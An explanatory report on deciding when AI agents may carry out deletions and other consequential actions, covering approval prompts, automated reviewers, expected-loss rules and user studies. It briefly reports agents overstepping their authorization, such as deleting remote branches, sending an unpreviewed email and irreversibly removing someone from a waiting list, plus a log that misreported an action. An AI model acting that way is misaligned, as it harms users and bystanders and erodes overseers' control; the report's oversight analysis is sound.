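# When to let an AI agent carry out deletions and other consequential actions

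## What it means to hand an action to an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools, such as a file system, an email account or a database. A chatbot can suggest which files to delete from a cluttered folder, while an agent with access to the folder can delete them. General-purpose agents now browse the web, write files, send emails and run commands on a user's computer. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) observes that this changes the user's job from judging answers to deciding what to hand over, how much freedom to grant and when to step in. The decision matters most for consequential actions, meaning those where a mistake would do serious harm, be hard to undo or affect other people. Deleting files is the clearest example, but sending a message, spending money and changing a live system can also qualify.

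### From a request to a tool call

By itself, a language model produces only text. To let it act, a developer wraps it in a harness, a program that carries out the model's requests to use tools and can stop or question any of them. Each request, known as a tool call, names a tool and gives the details it needs, such as which file to delete. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes this process as a cycle in its developer documentation. The model receives the user's prompt, descriptions of the tools, and the conversation so far. It replies with text, tool calls, or both. The harness runs the calls and returns the results, the model replies again, and the cycle ends at the first reply without a tool call. In Anthropic's example, a programmer asks in one sentence for a fix to some failing tests, and the agent makes five tool calls: it runs the tests and gets three failures, opens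 two files, edits one, and runs the tests again. It then reports that they pass.

Suppose someone types "clear the old files out of our shared folder". The agent would probably list the folder's contents, check the date on each file, pick the ones it considers old, and call a delete tool with their names. In picking those files, the model has given "old" a meaning that the user never specified.

The model chooses which tools to call, but the harness controls whether those calls run. A developer can let some tools run without asking, block others, and leave the rest to a general setting. When the harness rejects a call, the model gets a rejection message instead of a result. According to Anthropic, the model then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed, so a rejected call does not necessarily end the task.

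An approval prompt pauses the cycle after the model makes a call and before the harness runs it. The sample prompt in Anthropic's manual for Claude Code, its agent for programmers, has a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command, and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The user can answer yes or no for that command alone, or can give one of two answers that also affect later actions: yes, and skip the question for similar commands in future, or yes, and turn later approvals over to an automated reviewer.

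A harness also needs a way to tell which calls need a prompt. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools, recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, but its specification leaves the form of the interaction to each application. A tool's publisher can attach hints to it. A Model Context Protocol (2026) post explains the four that bear on risk: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes destroy something or only add, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool reaches outside a closed system. By default, a tool without hints is treated as the worst case on all four. The post gives an example similar to the shared folder, in which a user asks for a clean-up of old files, the agent tries to use a delete tool, and a dialog lists what will be deleted.

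The standard's designers argued from the start about how useful such hints are, since a dishonest publisher can label a tool that deletes files as read-only. Even an honest hint describes only the tool, so the hint is the same whether the agent deletes one empty draft or a department's archive.

### What a request authorizes

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, defines delegation as including the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability as well as labour, with clear boundaries for each party's role. In everyday use, the boundaries are rarely so clear. An agent's authorization scope is what the user's request permits it to do, which can be much less than what it is technically able to do. According to Anthropic, Claude Code can run any command that its user could run from the command line, but a user who asks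 it to fix a bug has not agreed to all of those commands.

Overreach is an action outside the authorization scope, whether or not it causes harm. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example similar to the shared folder. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work within a code project. The agent listed the branches on the remote server, matched them against a pattern and issued a delete, although the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. Anthropic's rule for its automated reviewer is that whatever the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. Under that rule, a request to clear out old files authorizes the goal but not any particular list of files.

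There is an obvious complaint against so strict a reading. People delegate in order not to spell everything out, and an agent that could do only what its user had spelled out would save little work. But the rule has most force where a wrong guess is expensive, and deletion is often such a case. Anthropic also separates two ways of guessing wrong. An overeager agent understands the goal and goes further than the user would approve. An agent that makes an honest mistake misjudges what its action will touch, for instance by taking a shared file for the user's own. Better information about ownership would help with the honest mistake and might do nothing for the overeagerness. (Anthropic names two further causes of dangerous actions: hostile instructions planted in something the agent reads, and a model that pursues goals of its own.)

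### Trust, reliance and how much to hand over

*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on how people come to rely on machines, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The "agent" can be a machine or a person. Lee and See distinguish this attitude from the behaviour of reliance, which also depends on workload, the time available, the person's confidence in doing the job by hand, and the effort of engaging the automation. Someone can distrust an agent and still click "yes" all afternoon because a deadline is near. People's questionnaire answers can therefore differ from their click records even when they answer honestly.

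Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Too much trust leads to misuse. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in while a faulty navigation system let the ship drift off course for 24 hours and run aground. People who trust automation too little may not use it, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Appropriate reliance means using the agent for tasks it does well enough, and withholding other tasks or checking its work on them.

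One overall level of trust is too coarse for deciding which actions to hand to an agent. Lee and See argue that trust should match each separate function of a system (functional specificity) and change as the system's capability changes from moment to moment (temporal specificity). An agent may be excellent at finding files that nobody has opened for three years and poor at telling which of them the auditors will ask for. A user with calibrated trust would let the agent search but check which files it selected before any were deleted. Lee and See also distinguish three bases for trust: performance (how reliably the automation has done the job), process (whether its way of working suits the situation) and purpose (whether its designers intended this use). A month of faultless deletions is evidence of performance, but the user can infer little from it about whether the agent's way of recognizing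 old files will work in an unfamiliar folder.

People also have to choose how much of a task to hand over. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) set out a scale of ten levels in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 5 the computer carries out its own suggestion if the person approves, at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto, and at level 7 the computer acts and then informs the person. At level 10 it acts and ignores the person. They also divided work into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, acting) and argued that each stage can have its own level. In the shared folder, an agent might list and sort the files unaided while a person keeps the choice and the deletion. The scale covers only one human and one computer, so it has no natural place for a second computer that checks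 the first.

*Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019) proposes four factors behind people's preferences for delegating tasks to AI. Motivation covers how much the person enjoys the task, values it or wants to master it. Difficulty covers effort, expertise, confidence in human ability, and the need for creativity or social skill. Risk covers accountability, uncertainty and the impact of failure. Trust covers the machine's perceived ability, its fit with the person's values and the need for explanations. To test these factors, Lubars and Tan drew up 100 tasks, from diagnosing cancer to reading a child a bedtime story. Paid online workers in the United States each rated one task and chose among four degrees of delegation: the human alone, the human with help from AI, the AI with suggestions or confirmation from the human, and the AI alone.

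Few of the 992 usable responses chose to leave a task to the AI alone, and no task's average response was closest to that option. The most popular choice was for a human to lead with AI help. Belief in the AI's ability correlated most strongly with willingness to delegate, at 0.52 when respondents imagined doing the task themselves and 0.59 when they imagined asking someone else to do it. No component of risk correlated significantly with willingness to delegate after Lubars and Tan corrected for the number of tests they had run. Respondents rated scheduling an important business meeting as riskier than reading bedtime stories but were more willing to delegate it (3.0 against 1.8 on a four-point scale), apparently because people want to read to their children themselves.

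The survey is weak evidence that risk hardly matters. Each task had about five raters in each version of the survey, the raters agreed little with one another, and all of them were imagining an AI rather than using one. More important for deletions, the survey compared different tasks rather than safer and riskier versions of the same task.

### What makes an action risky

The same request can lead to a harmless deletion or a disastrous one, depending mostly on five properties of the action. For example, "clear the old files out of our shared folder" can lead to a deletion that rates low or high on each property.

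| Property | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the loss | Installers that anyone can download again | The only signed copy of a contract |
| Reversibility | The files go to a recycle bin that keeps them for a month | Permanent deletion with no backup |
| Number of items | Four files | Every file in every subfolder older than a cut-off date |
| Effect on other people | Drafts that only the user ever opened | Files that colleagues or clients still work from |
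| Doubt about what the user meant | The user named the files | The user wrote "old" and nothing else |

How large a loss an action could cause and whether the action can be reversed are separate questions, though they are easy to confuse. In the tasks Pochampally and colleagues designed for an experiment, comparing three internship offers and emailing a professor both carried moderate stakes, but only the email was irreversible. Tomašev and colleagues likewise list criticality and reversibility as separate characteristics of a task, and they count deleting a database as irreversible, along with executing a financial trade and sending an external email.

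The type of operation is a rough guide to whether an action can be undone. *Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026) describes reading as low in consequence and deletion as destructive and difficult to undo. But anyone can restore a file that was deleted to a recycle bin, while overwriting a spreadsheet, which counts as an update, may be permanent. Reversibility also depends heavily on which system the action affects. Claude Code takes a snapshot of a file before editing it, but Anthropic warns that these snapshots don't cover actions on remote systems such as databases. They may well not cover a shared folder that an agent reaches through a cloud service either. Someone also has to notice the loss in time to undo it. A missing file is easy to overlook, and the recycle bin may be emptied before anyone looks for it.

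Acting on more items at once increases the possible loss and makes the user's confirmation a weaker check, because someone who can read a dialog listing six file names will not read one listing six thousand. When the action affects other people's files, the user's consent is not enough, since they can accept a risk to their own work but have no right to accept it for a colleague who was never asked.

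Unlike the other properties, doubt about what the user meant lies in the request, not in the files. The agent can reduce it before proposing a deletion by asking whether "old" means untouched for two years or left over from a finished project. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from the study of organizations for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without critical thought. They want agents to think critically about a request that breaks no rule but is ambiguous in its context.

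### Four arrangements for one action

For any single action there are four arrangements to choose from.

1. The person does it. The agent can still find the old files and draw up a list, but a human hand deletes them.
2. The agent does it after a person approves. The harness holds the delete call and shows an approval prompt.
3. The agent does it after an automated reviewer approves. A separate model or rule set allows or blocks the call in the person's place.
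4. The agent does it freely, with undo available. Nobody checks beforehand, and the user relies on restoring whatever should not have gone.

When a person does the work, it takes their time, and people delete the wrong file too. Approval by a person depends on how closely they pay attention, which tends to decline when they must answer many prompts. This is called approval fatigue. Any reviewer, human or automated, has a detection rate, which is the share of wrong or harmful actions it stops. It also produces false blocks, where it stops an action that was wanted and safe. Letting the agent act freely and undoing its errors works only if the action can be reversed and someone notices the error while it still can be.

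Current products already mix these arrangements. In Claude Code's manual mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the harness asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions instead. Auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code, so a user who changes nothing begins with an automated reviewer. According to Anthropic's account of the design, reading a file still runs without review, and so does editing one inside the current project, because the user can inspect such edits later through version control, which records successive versions of files.

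How much oversight to require thus depends more on the action than on the agent. In the shared folder, an agent could list the files unsupervised, move the abandoned drafts to the recycle bin after an automated reviewer approved the tool call, and wait for a person's approval before emptying the bin.

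## When asking a person first is worth its cost

An approval prompt always takes some of a person's time, but it helps only when the person stops a mistake. Deciding whether to show one means weighing a small, certain loss of time against the larger harm a mistake might cause. Software designers worked on this problem long before language models could delete anything.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

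*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft research system that scanned a user's email and offered to put meetings in the calendar. For each message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in a draft appointment.

Horvitz's proposal was to pick the option with the highest expected utility, meaning its value averaged over the chance that the user wants the action and the chance that they don't. Compare acting with doing nothing. A wanted action brings some gain and an unwanted one does some harm, so acting is better once the probability that the user wants it exceeds

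harm ÷ (harm + gain).

This threshold is low for a calendar window. If an unwanted window causes the user 10 cents' worth of annoyance and a wanted one saves 40 cents' worth of effort, LookOut should open it whenever the probability is above 20 percent. The threshold is far higher for a permanent deletion. If deleting the right files saves 20 dollars of work and deleting the wrong ones loses 5,000 dollars, the threshold is 5,000 ÷ 5,020, or 99.6 percent, so an agent that is 99 percent sure should leave the files alone.

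Asking is usually a little worse than acting when the user wants the action, and much better when they don't. Horvitz therefore derived two thresholds for the probability that the user wants the action, one between doing nothing and asking, and one between asking and acting. Suppose that, for the same deletion, a question costs 1 dollar of the user's time and the user always answers correctly. The agent should do nothing if the probability is below 5 percent, ask if it is between 5 and 99.98 percent, and act without asking only if it is higher, so in practice it would ask about nearly every deletion.

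Both thresholds shift with circumstances. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is deep in other work, which raises the threshold for acting, while a rushed user loses more when the system fails to help, which lowers it. LookOut's users could enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds by hand. When the system is unsure, Horvitz also recommended "doing less" but doing it correctly. For example, if LookOut could not work out the day and time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week.

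This framework leaves out a problem with asking about deletions. LookOut prompted users to say whether they wanted to schedule a meeting, which they knew. A user asked to approve the deletion of 200 files may not know whether any of them still matters, or may not look.

### A rule for a single action

A rule that allows for a fallible reviewer needs four quantities. Let p be the chance that the proposed action is wrong, L the average loss if a wrong action runs, d the reviewer's detection rate, and c the cost of one review. Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. With one, the reviewer stops a share d of the wrong actions, so the expected loss drops by p × d × L. Against that saving stand the cost of the review and the cost of false blocks, which is the chance that the action was fine, times the chance that the reviewer stops it anyway, times the cost of the resulting delay. Asking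 pays when

p × d × L > c + the cost of false blocks.

Suppose an agent proposes to permanently delete the old files from a shared folder. There is a 1 percent chance that the selection is wrong, and a wrong deletion would cost 5,000 dollars. Both of these numbers are illustrative. The two detection rates, 13.6 and 89 percent, come from experiments on whether people catch a harmful action when asked to approve it.

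| Arrangement | Expected loss (dollars) | Saving (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent deletion, no review | 50.00 | none |
| Permanent deletion, reviewer stops 13.6 percent of errors | 43.20 | 6.80 |
| Permanent deletion, reviewer stops 89 percent of errors | 5.50 | 44.50 |
| No review, 95 percent chance of recovery at a cost of 20 dollars | 2.69 | 47.31 |

In the last row, a wrong deletion causes a loss of 20 dollars in 95 cases out of 100 and 5,000 dollars in the other five. The average loss is therefore 269 dollars instead of 5,000, and 1 percent of 269 dollars is 2.69 dollars.

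A one-minute review costs 1 dollar if the reviewer's time costs 60 dollars an hour. If the reviewer also blocks 5 percent of good deletions, and each false block costs 10 dollars to sort out, that adds about 50 cents per review. The review is therefore worth it if it saves more than roughly 1.50 dollars. For the permanent deletion, both reviewers save well over that amount, so even a reviewer who misses most errors is better than none.

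Undo does better than either reviewer if recovery is likely enough. A reviewer would have to stop almost 95 percent of wrong deletions to match a 95 percent chance of recovery. If the chance of recovery is below about 89 percent, the careful reviewer does better, and at 50 percent the expected loss without review is back up to 25.10 dollars. Once good recovery is in place, adding a reviewer saves much less. The careful reviewer saves a further 2.39 dollars, which is still more than the 1.50 dollars a review costs, but the inattentive one saves only 37 cents.

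The rule can mislead because d is the share of errors the reviewer catches, while L is the average loss per error. A reviewer who catches every installer wrongly chosen for deletion but misses the only signed contract could have an excellent detection rate and prevent almost none of the loss. The value of review depends on the share of the loss it prevents.

### When approval is not enough

The rule compares asking a person with letting the agent go ahead, but leaves out the possibility that the agent should not do the deletion at all, even with approval. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes that possibility in a model of agents that rely on stored information that may be out of date. In its example, an agent has a delivery address saved sixty days ago. The agent can reasonably use the address unchecked for routine printed documents, but it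 should confirm the address before shipping something valuable, and decline if it can't.

As the loss from a mistake grows, with everything else fixed, the agent's best choice provably moves from going ahead to checking with a person, and then to declining. (The middle stage disappears if checking is too burdensome.) If the person can make mistakes, the agent should decline without checking once the possible loss is large enough, because even a "yes" would leave too much risk. A check is useful only if some possible answer would change what happens next, so a prompt that the user is certain to approve has no value, however serious the action is.

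The same calculation applies to the shared folder. Suppose that leaving the files for a person to delete costs 20 dollars, a check costs 1 dollar, and the reviewer is right 89 percent of the time about both good and bad deletions. The agent should then delete without asking if a mistaken deletion would cost less than about 380 dollars, ask for approval if it would cost between 380 and about 15,000 dollars, and leave the files to a person if it would cost more. If the loss would be 5,000 dollars, the agent should ask for approval.

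With the reviewer who stops only 13.6 percent of errors, the result is different. An approved deletion still carries an expected loss of about 43 dollars, more than twice what it costs for a person to do the work. So an inattentive approval can be better than no approval and still be the wrong arrangement. (A person working by hand also makes mistakes, and a fair comparison would add those to the 20 dollars.)

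Wang and colleagues also built a gate that chooses its checks this way and tested it on ToolSandbox, a simulated environment for tool-using agents. Compared with a fixed checking policy that had the same information, the gate cut the average cost of checking by 33.9 percent, and neither policy approved any harmful actions. But the gate let only 44 percent of the proposed actions proceed, though two-thirds of the actions in that test were harmful if nobody checked them. The checks were also simulated, with known reliability, so the result shows only that the calculation works when its inputs are correct.

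### When to check during a long task

Deletion usually comes at the end of a chain of steps, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) worked out where in such a chain to interrupt the user. They first watched eight people supervise three existing agents on five tasks, including booking travel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight disliked waiting until the end to check the result.

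When something had gone wrong, the participants mostly followed the same pattern:

1. Confirm: compare the result with what they had wanted.
2. Diagnose: go through the agent's history from the beginning to find the first wrong step.
3. Correct: tell the agent how to fix that step.
4. Redo: wait while the agent repeats the work from there.

All 40 trials reached the first stage, 35 reached diagnosis and 33 reached correction. A frequent error was a mismatch between the agent's log and its action. In one case the log recorded a click on July 4th, but the screenshot showed July 9th. A person who checked only the log would have approved the wrong date.

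The model uses this pattern to calculate expected time. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i and the next check, which takes time whether or not it finds an error, comes after step j. If all the steps in between were right, the agent carries on from j. If not, the first error could be at any step m in the interval. For each m, the model multiplies the probability that the first error is there by the time to inspect the steps up to m, correct the error, redo the work from m to j, and finish the rest of the task. The sum gives the expected time for a check at j. An algorithm works backwards from the last step to find the best next check for every possible starting point.

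More frequent checks take more confirmation time but leave less to search and redo after an error, so the best schedule depends heavily on how reliable the agent is at each step. In a simulated 16-step image-editing task, the model's best schedule had a check after nearly every step when the agent got 70 percent of steps right. Above 80 percent, the number of checks fell quickly, and at 99 percent a single check at the end was enough. When Zhou and colleagues made four steps in the middle less reliable than the others, the checks clustered around those four.

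Forty-eight people tested the model by supervising a simulated agent through online shopping, image editing and the cooking game Overcooked. Each person tried both the model's schedule of checks and a single check at the end. The model's schedule cut the average time by 13.54 percent, from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds, and 39 of the 48 people preferred it. Most of the gain came from errors early in a task, where the schedule cut the time by about 29 percent. It saved about 2 percent for errors in the middle and added 4.5 percent for late errors.

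This is good evidence that well-placed checks save time when agents fail often. It is much weaker evidence about deletion, because the model measures an error only by the time needed to find it and redo the work, and a permanent deletion can't be undone. In a 16-step task where the agent is right 99 percent of the time at each step and permanently deletes files at step 10, the model would put its one check at the end. There is already almost a 10 percent chance that the agent has made a mistake by step 10, and at a check six steps later the user could only find out what is gone. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their model counts only time, and they suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy. Adding the loss L to the penalty for an error at step 10 would have much the same effect, because it would move a check to just before the deletion.

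The model also effectively sets d at 100 percent, since a user who checks always sees the error. In the first study, participants missed an error in 5 of the 40 trials. The later experiment probably encouraged vigilance too, because six of each person's seven trials contained an error. Someone whose agent fails once a month has less reason to look closely.

### The value of waiting

Permanent deletion also takes away the chance to decide later with better information, a loss the simple rule leaves out. Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied the same problem for land development in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. They found that when development is irreversible and its environmental costs are uncertain, efficient policy will generally hold back some of it.

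*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the argument in two periods. A planner can develop a tract of land now, which settles its use for both periods, or preserve it and choose in the second period, after learning what the land is worth in each use. The option value is the expected value of choosing after learning this, minus the value of the best choice the planner could make today on averages alone. It is never negative, and it doesn't depend on any dislike of risk, so a planner who cares only about average returns should count it as well.

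Suppose again that clearing the folder is worth 20 dollars, but this time a wrong deletion loses only 1,000. Deleting today has a 99 percent chance of gaining 20 dollars and a 1 percent chance of losing 1,000, for an average gain of 9.80. Now suppose the user waits a month, and anyone who still needs a file speaks up in that time. In 99 cases out of 100 nobody does and the user deletes the folder, so the average gain is 19.80 dollars. Waiting therefore has an option value of 10 dollars, before subtracting the cost of a month's clutter. If that clutter costs less than 10 dollars, waiting is the better choice, even though deleting today has a positive expected value.

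Moving the files to a recycle bin removes even the clutter, while the files can still be restored. Systems that stage an agent's changes have a similar advantage. But under Fisher's condition, waiting is worth something only if it brings information. Keeping the files recoverable is worth nothing if nobody opens the folder during the month, or if the bin empties itself in January and the auditors come in the spring. An approval prompt that the user answers on the spot brings in whatever the user already knows. A message asking colleagues to claim their files within two weeks would often bring in more.

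### Matching the oversight to the task

Tomašev and colleagues reach similar conclusions in their framework for delegation, starting from a longer list of task characteristics. Of these, uncertainty affects p in the rule, criticality and reversibility affect L, and verifiability (how hard and expensive it is to check a result) affects both d and c.

One practical proposal is to delegate a task only if someone can check its outcome precisely, and otherwise to split it into smaller tasks until that is possible. "Clear out the old files" is too vague because there is no agreed answer to check against. It could be split into "list every file that nobody has opened since 2023" and "delete exactly the files on this list", which can both be checked. Splitting the request this way makes the reviewer more likely to catch a mistake without having to be more vigilant.

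The proposal also matches permissions to the stakes. An agent can hold a standing permission for routine, reversible work, but for high-stakes work it should receive access only for the task in hand, with a person's approval where appropriate. The system can automatically reassign a reversible sub-task that fails, but it should stop the work or bring in a person when the failed sub-task is irreversible and critical. Tasks that are short, certain and unimportant fall below a "complexity floor" and should skip the whole procedure, because arranging and verifying the delegation can take more effort than the task is worth.

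Tomašev and colleagues argue for their framework without testing it experimentally. To avoid tiring people with alarms, they would let a task run without interruption if either its criticality or its uncertainty is low. But expected loss is the probability of a failure multiplied by the size of the loss, so it can be large even when uncertainty is low. An agent with a 0.1 percent chance of wiping an archive worth a million dollars has an expected loss of 1,000 dollars. Their separate requirement that agents get explicit confirmation before any irreversible or high-consequence action would catch this case, so the two proposals are best read together.

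### The tiered rule in published guidance

Most published guidance sorts actions into tiers rather than calculating whether to ask. Cloudscape Design System's *User authorized actions* (2025), part of Amazon's public design guidelines, recommends simple authorization for low-risk changes, such as adding a tag to a server, and additional confirmation for serious or irreversible ones, such as deleting stored data. It says the dialog should list the affected resources and state whether the change is permanent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes a sharper distinction, in which irreversible actions always warrant approval and reversible ones generally do not. It also lists scope, cost, novelty and the agent's confidence as considerations.

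The main government guidance is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), released with the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) and four other agencies from Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. The agencies advise organizations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to require a person's approval where an error would do serious harm, as with the deletion of critical records. They suggest approval by several agents for moderate stakes, and a person's approval as well for high stakes. System designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval.

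In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to review and approve the agents' actions. The advice followed an incident in which an agent removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list and could not reverse it.

The table below compares the formula with the simplest version of the tiered rule, which requires approval only for irreversible actions. The inputs are again illustrative, and a review is worthwhile if it saves more than $1.50.

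| Action | p | L (dollars) | Tiered rule | Saving at d = 89 percent | Saving at d = 13.6 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently delete a temporary file that a program will rebuild | 1 percent | 2 | Ask | 0.02 | Under 0.01 |
| Permanently delete the old files in the shared folder | 1 percent | 5,000 | Ask | 44.50 | 6.80 |
| Move the same files to a recycle bin | 1 percent | 269 | Don't ask | 2.39 | 0.37 |
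| Change prices in a list that sales staff are quoting from | 5 percent | 400 | Don't ask | 17.80 | 2.72 |

The tiered rule gets the important case right because permanence keeps L high. It also produces a pointless prompt for the temporary file and none for the price list, where a mistake could reach customers before anyone restores the old version. Sending a wrong quote is itself irreversible, so the rule does cover the price list if someone applies it properly, but the harness detects only an edit to a file, and the quotes go out later from other people's computers. For the recycle bin, the right answer depends on the reviewer, and the tiers don't account for that.

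The agencies' version is closer to the formula, since impact and likelihood are roughly L and p, but it has no term for detection. Detection also matters for Cloudscape's additional confirmation, because a second dialog helps only if the user catches something they missed in the first. The second dialog could save at most 5.50 dollars of expected loss with the careful reviewer and 43.20 dollars with the inattentive one, but an inattentive reviewer who has just clicked through one dialog may well click through the next.

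Tiers still have advantages. Nobody has to estimate a probability before each tool call, and an auditor can check afterwards whether the harness followed the rule. A fixed list of actions also applies however confident the agent is, whereas a formula that takes p from the agent's own confidence would let an overconfident agent skip review. A sensible compromise would be to keep the tiers and use the formula to decide which actions belong in each one.

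### What has to be measured

Applying this theory requires numbers that it does not supply. The error rate p varies with the agent, the request and the folder, and small error rates are hard to measure. An agent with a true error rate of 1 percent has a 37 percent chance of making its first 100 deletions correctly. A user would need to see about 300 correct deletions in a row, all of a similar kind, to rule out a 1 percent rate with 95 percent confidence.

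The loss L is even harder to estimate. People often don't learn what a file was worth until they go looking for it, and in a shared folder the loss may fall on someone the user never thought of. A few very large losses can also dominate the average, so it is hard to estimate from years of minor mistakes.

The downside of asking a person first depends on what else is waiting for that person. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that share one supervisor. Each agent can search for missing information, do other work, or queue a question for the supervisor, who is only sometimes available and answers one question at a time. They show that no ranking that scores each agent separately can be optimal, because one agent's question delays the others. In 864 simulated cases, a policy based on estimates of how pairs of tasks delay each other had an average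 cost 18 to 31 percent lower than three standard rules for when to ask. They assume that the supervisor always answers correctly, however long the queue is.

Real supervisors may pay less attention as prompts increase, in which case the detection rate d depends on the number of prompts. Suppose a careful reviewer sees one consequential deletion a day and the harness adds fifty prompts about temporary files. Those fifty prompts save less than a dollar in expected losses and take 50 dollars' worth of time. If clicking through them also lowers the reviewer's detection rate on the consequential deletion from 89 to 50 percent, the saving there falls from 44.50 to 25 dollars. Calculating each prompt's value separately misses this loss. Its size depends on how quickly people's attention fades, which has to be measured in people.

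## What people say agents should ask about

In surveys and interviews, people mostly want an agent to ask before it does something permanent or something that others will see. They are much more comfortable letting it search, read and advise. The main evidence comes from an experiment with students, a study of software practitioners and a survey about sharing personal data. All of it concerns what people say they want, not what they do when an agent asks for approval.

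### Five tasks with one agent

Pochampally and colleagues had 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and can edit files, run commands and send messages. All the students had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or a similar agent. Each student gave the agent the same five tasks in the same order, with invented documents and a test email account. After each task, they rated seven things from 1 to 5, including how successful the agent had been, how much they trusted it and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

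| Task | Success | Trust | Wish for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The students wanted approval for the email significantly more than for any other task. They also trusted the agent significantly less with the email than with any other task except the schedule. High stakes alone are not enough to make people want a prompt. The students wanted approval least for the submission check, even though it had the highest stakes, since a mistake could mean handing in the wrong version of graded work.

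It is harder to say what caused the loss of trust. In the submission check, the agent only named the file it took to be final and looked for missing materials, and the student could check its answer before submitting anything. The email differed in several ways at once: the agent sent it itself, nobody could take it back, and it reached a professor whose opinion mattered. The students also rated the agent's work on the email lower than on any other task, so some of the lost trust may be a reaction to a weaker result. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that separating these explanations would take an experiment that varies reversibility and visibility independently while holding the stakes constant.

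### Delegation regret

Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for dissatisfaction with an agent that acted without authorization, even when its output was good. They distinguish it from the loss of trust that follows a bad result and from an operator's confusion about what a machine has just done. A user with delegation regret understands what the agent did but wishes it had asked first.

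All 20 students commented that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. One student called it risky to let the agent send an email unchecked, but added that the agent "did a good job with the information provided". The reaction was milder in the scheduling task, where eight students were surprised that the agent had saved the schedule as a file. One complained that the agent had "failed to mention" the extra file, which suggests that a notice would have been enough.

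Whether the email was unauthorized is debatable, since the task was to write and send it. One student began an objection with "Even though I prompted OpenClaw to send the email once written". Sending the email was therefore within the scope of the authorization, but the students had not approved this particular email, whose wording they had never seen.

The same gap can exist in the shared folder, where a request to delete the old files doesn't approve a particular list of files. A prompt with only "Do you want to proceed?" would not help much, because the user has already asked for the deletion. When the students chose safeguards at the end of the session, 15 of the 20 asked for better previews and 13 for stronger confirmation prompts.

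*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults about 45 hypothetical tasks in nine areas of life, with each person rating one task per area. In communication, 25.3 percent of answers were for AI to do the entire task, the largest share of any area, compared with 15 percent across all areas. The email result therefore doesn't mean that people want to keep communication for themselves. Participants rated how much of the work AI should do, and someone could want it to do everything and still expect to see a message before it goes out.

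Some respondents described that arrangement in their own words. One wanted an AI to find and coordinate appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues call this bounded autonomy and describe it as a recurring preference, though only 8.8 percent of the written answers explicitly kept review, approval or the final decision for a person. Others may have wanted the same but not thought to say so, since the question was about how the AI should perform the task.

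### How software practitioners decide

Programmers who use agents see approval prompts every day, so their preferences are based on more experience. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

Of the 107 respondents, 98.1 percent said they were more likely to grant read-only access than other permissions, and 82.2 percent were more likely to grant a request in an isolated environment. For deleting files, 69.2 percent said they were less likely to give permission, and 23.4 percent said they never would. More respondents said they would never grant administrator-level access (56.1 percent) or access to sensitive data (61.7 percent). 67.3 percent were less likely to grant a request that did not match what they had asked for.

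One interviewee's agent once asked to delete the computer's entire C drive. The interviewee now questions any deletion the agent proposes and, if it turns out to be justified, prefers to do it by hand. This person also keeps backups and uses version control to recover from mistakes. Salerno and colleagues conclude that people consider both the type of action and whether they can undo it. That conclusion comes mainly from the interviews, because the survey asked about deleting files without distinguishing between moving them to the recycle bin and deleting them permanently.

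Practitioners use other methods of control besides approval prompts, and many combine several. About half (50.5 percent) set limits beforehand, for example by barring the agent from certain folders or commands. While the agent works, 69.2 percent interrupt, redirect or stop it when necessary, and 40.2 percent sometimes let it run with little active monitoring. Afterwards, 52.3 percent check the result. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and colleagues, 2026) found the same three stages among developers, plus a fourth activity, agreeing on goals and requirements with the agent before the work starts.

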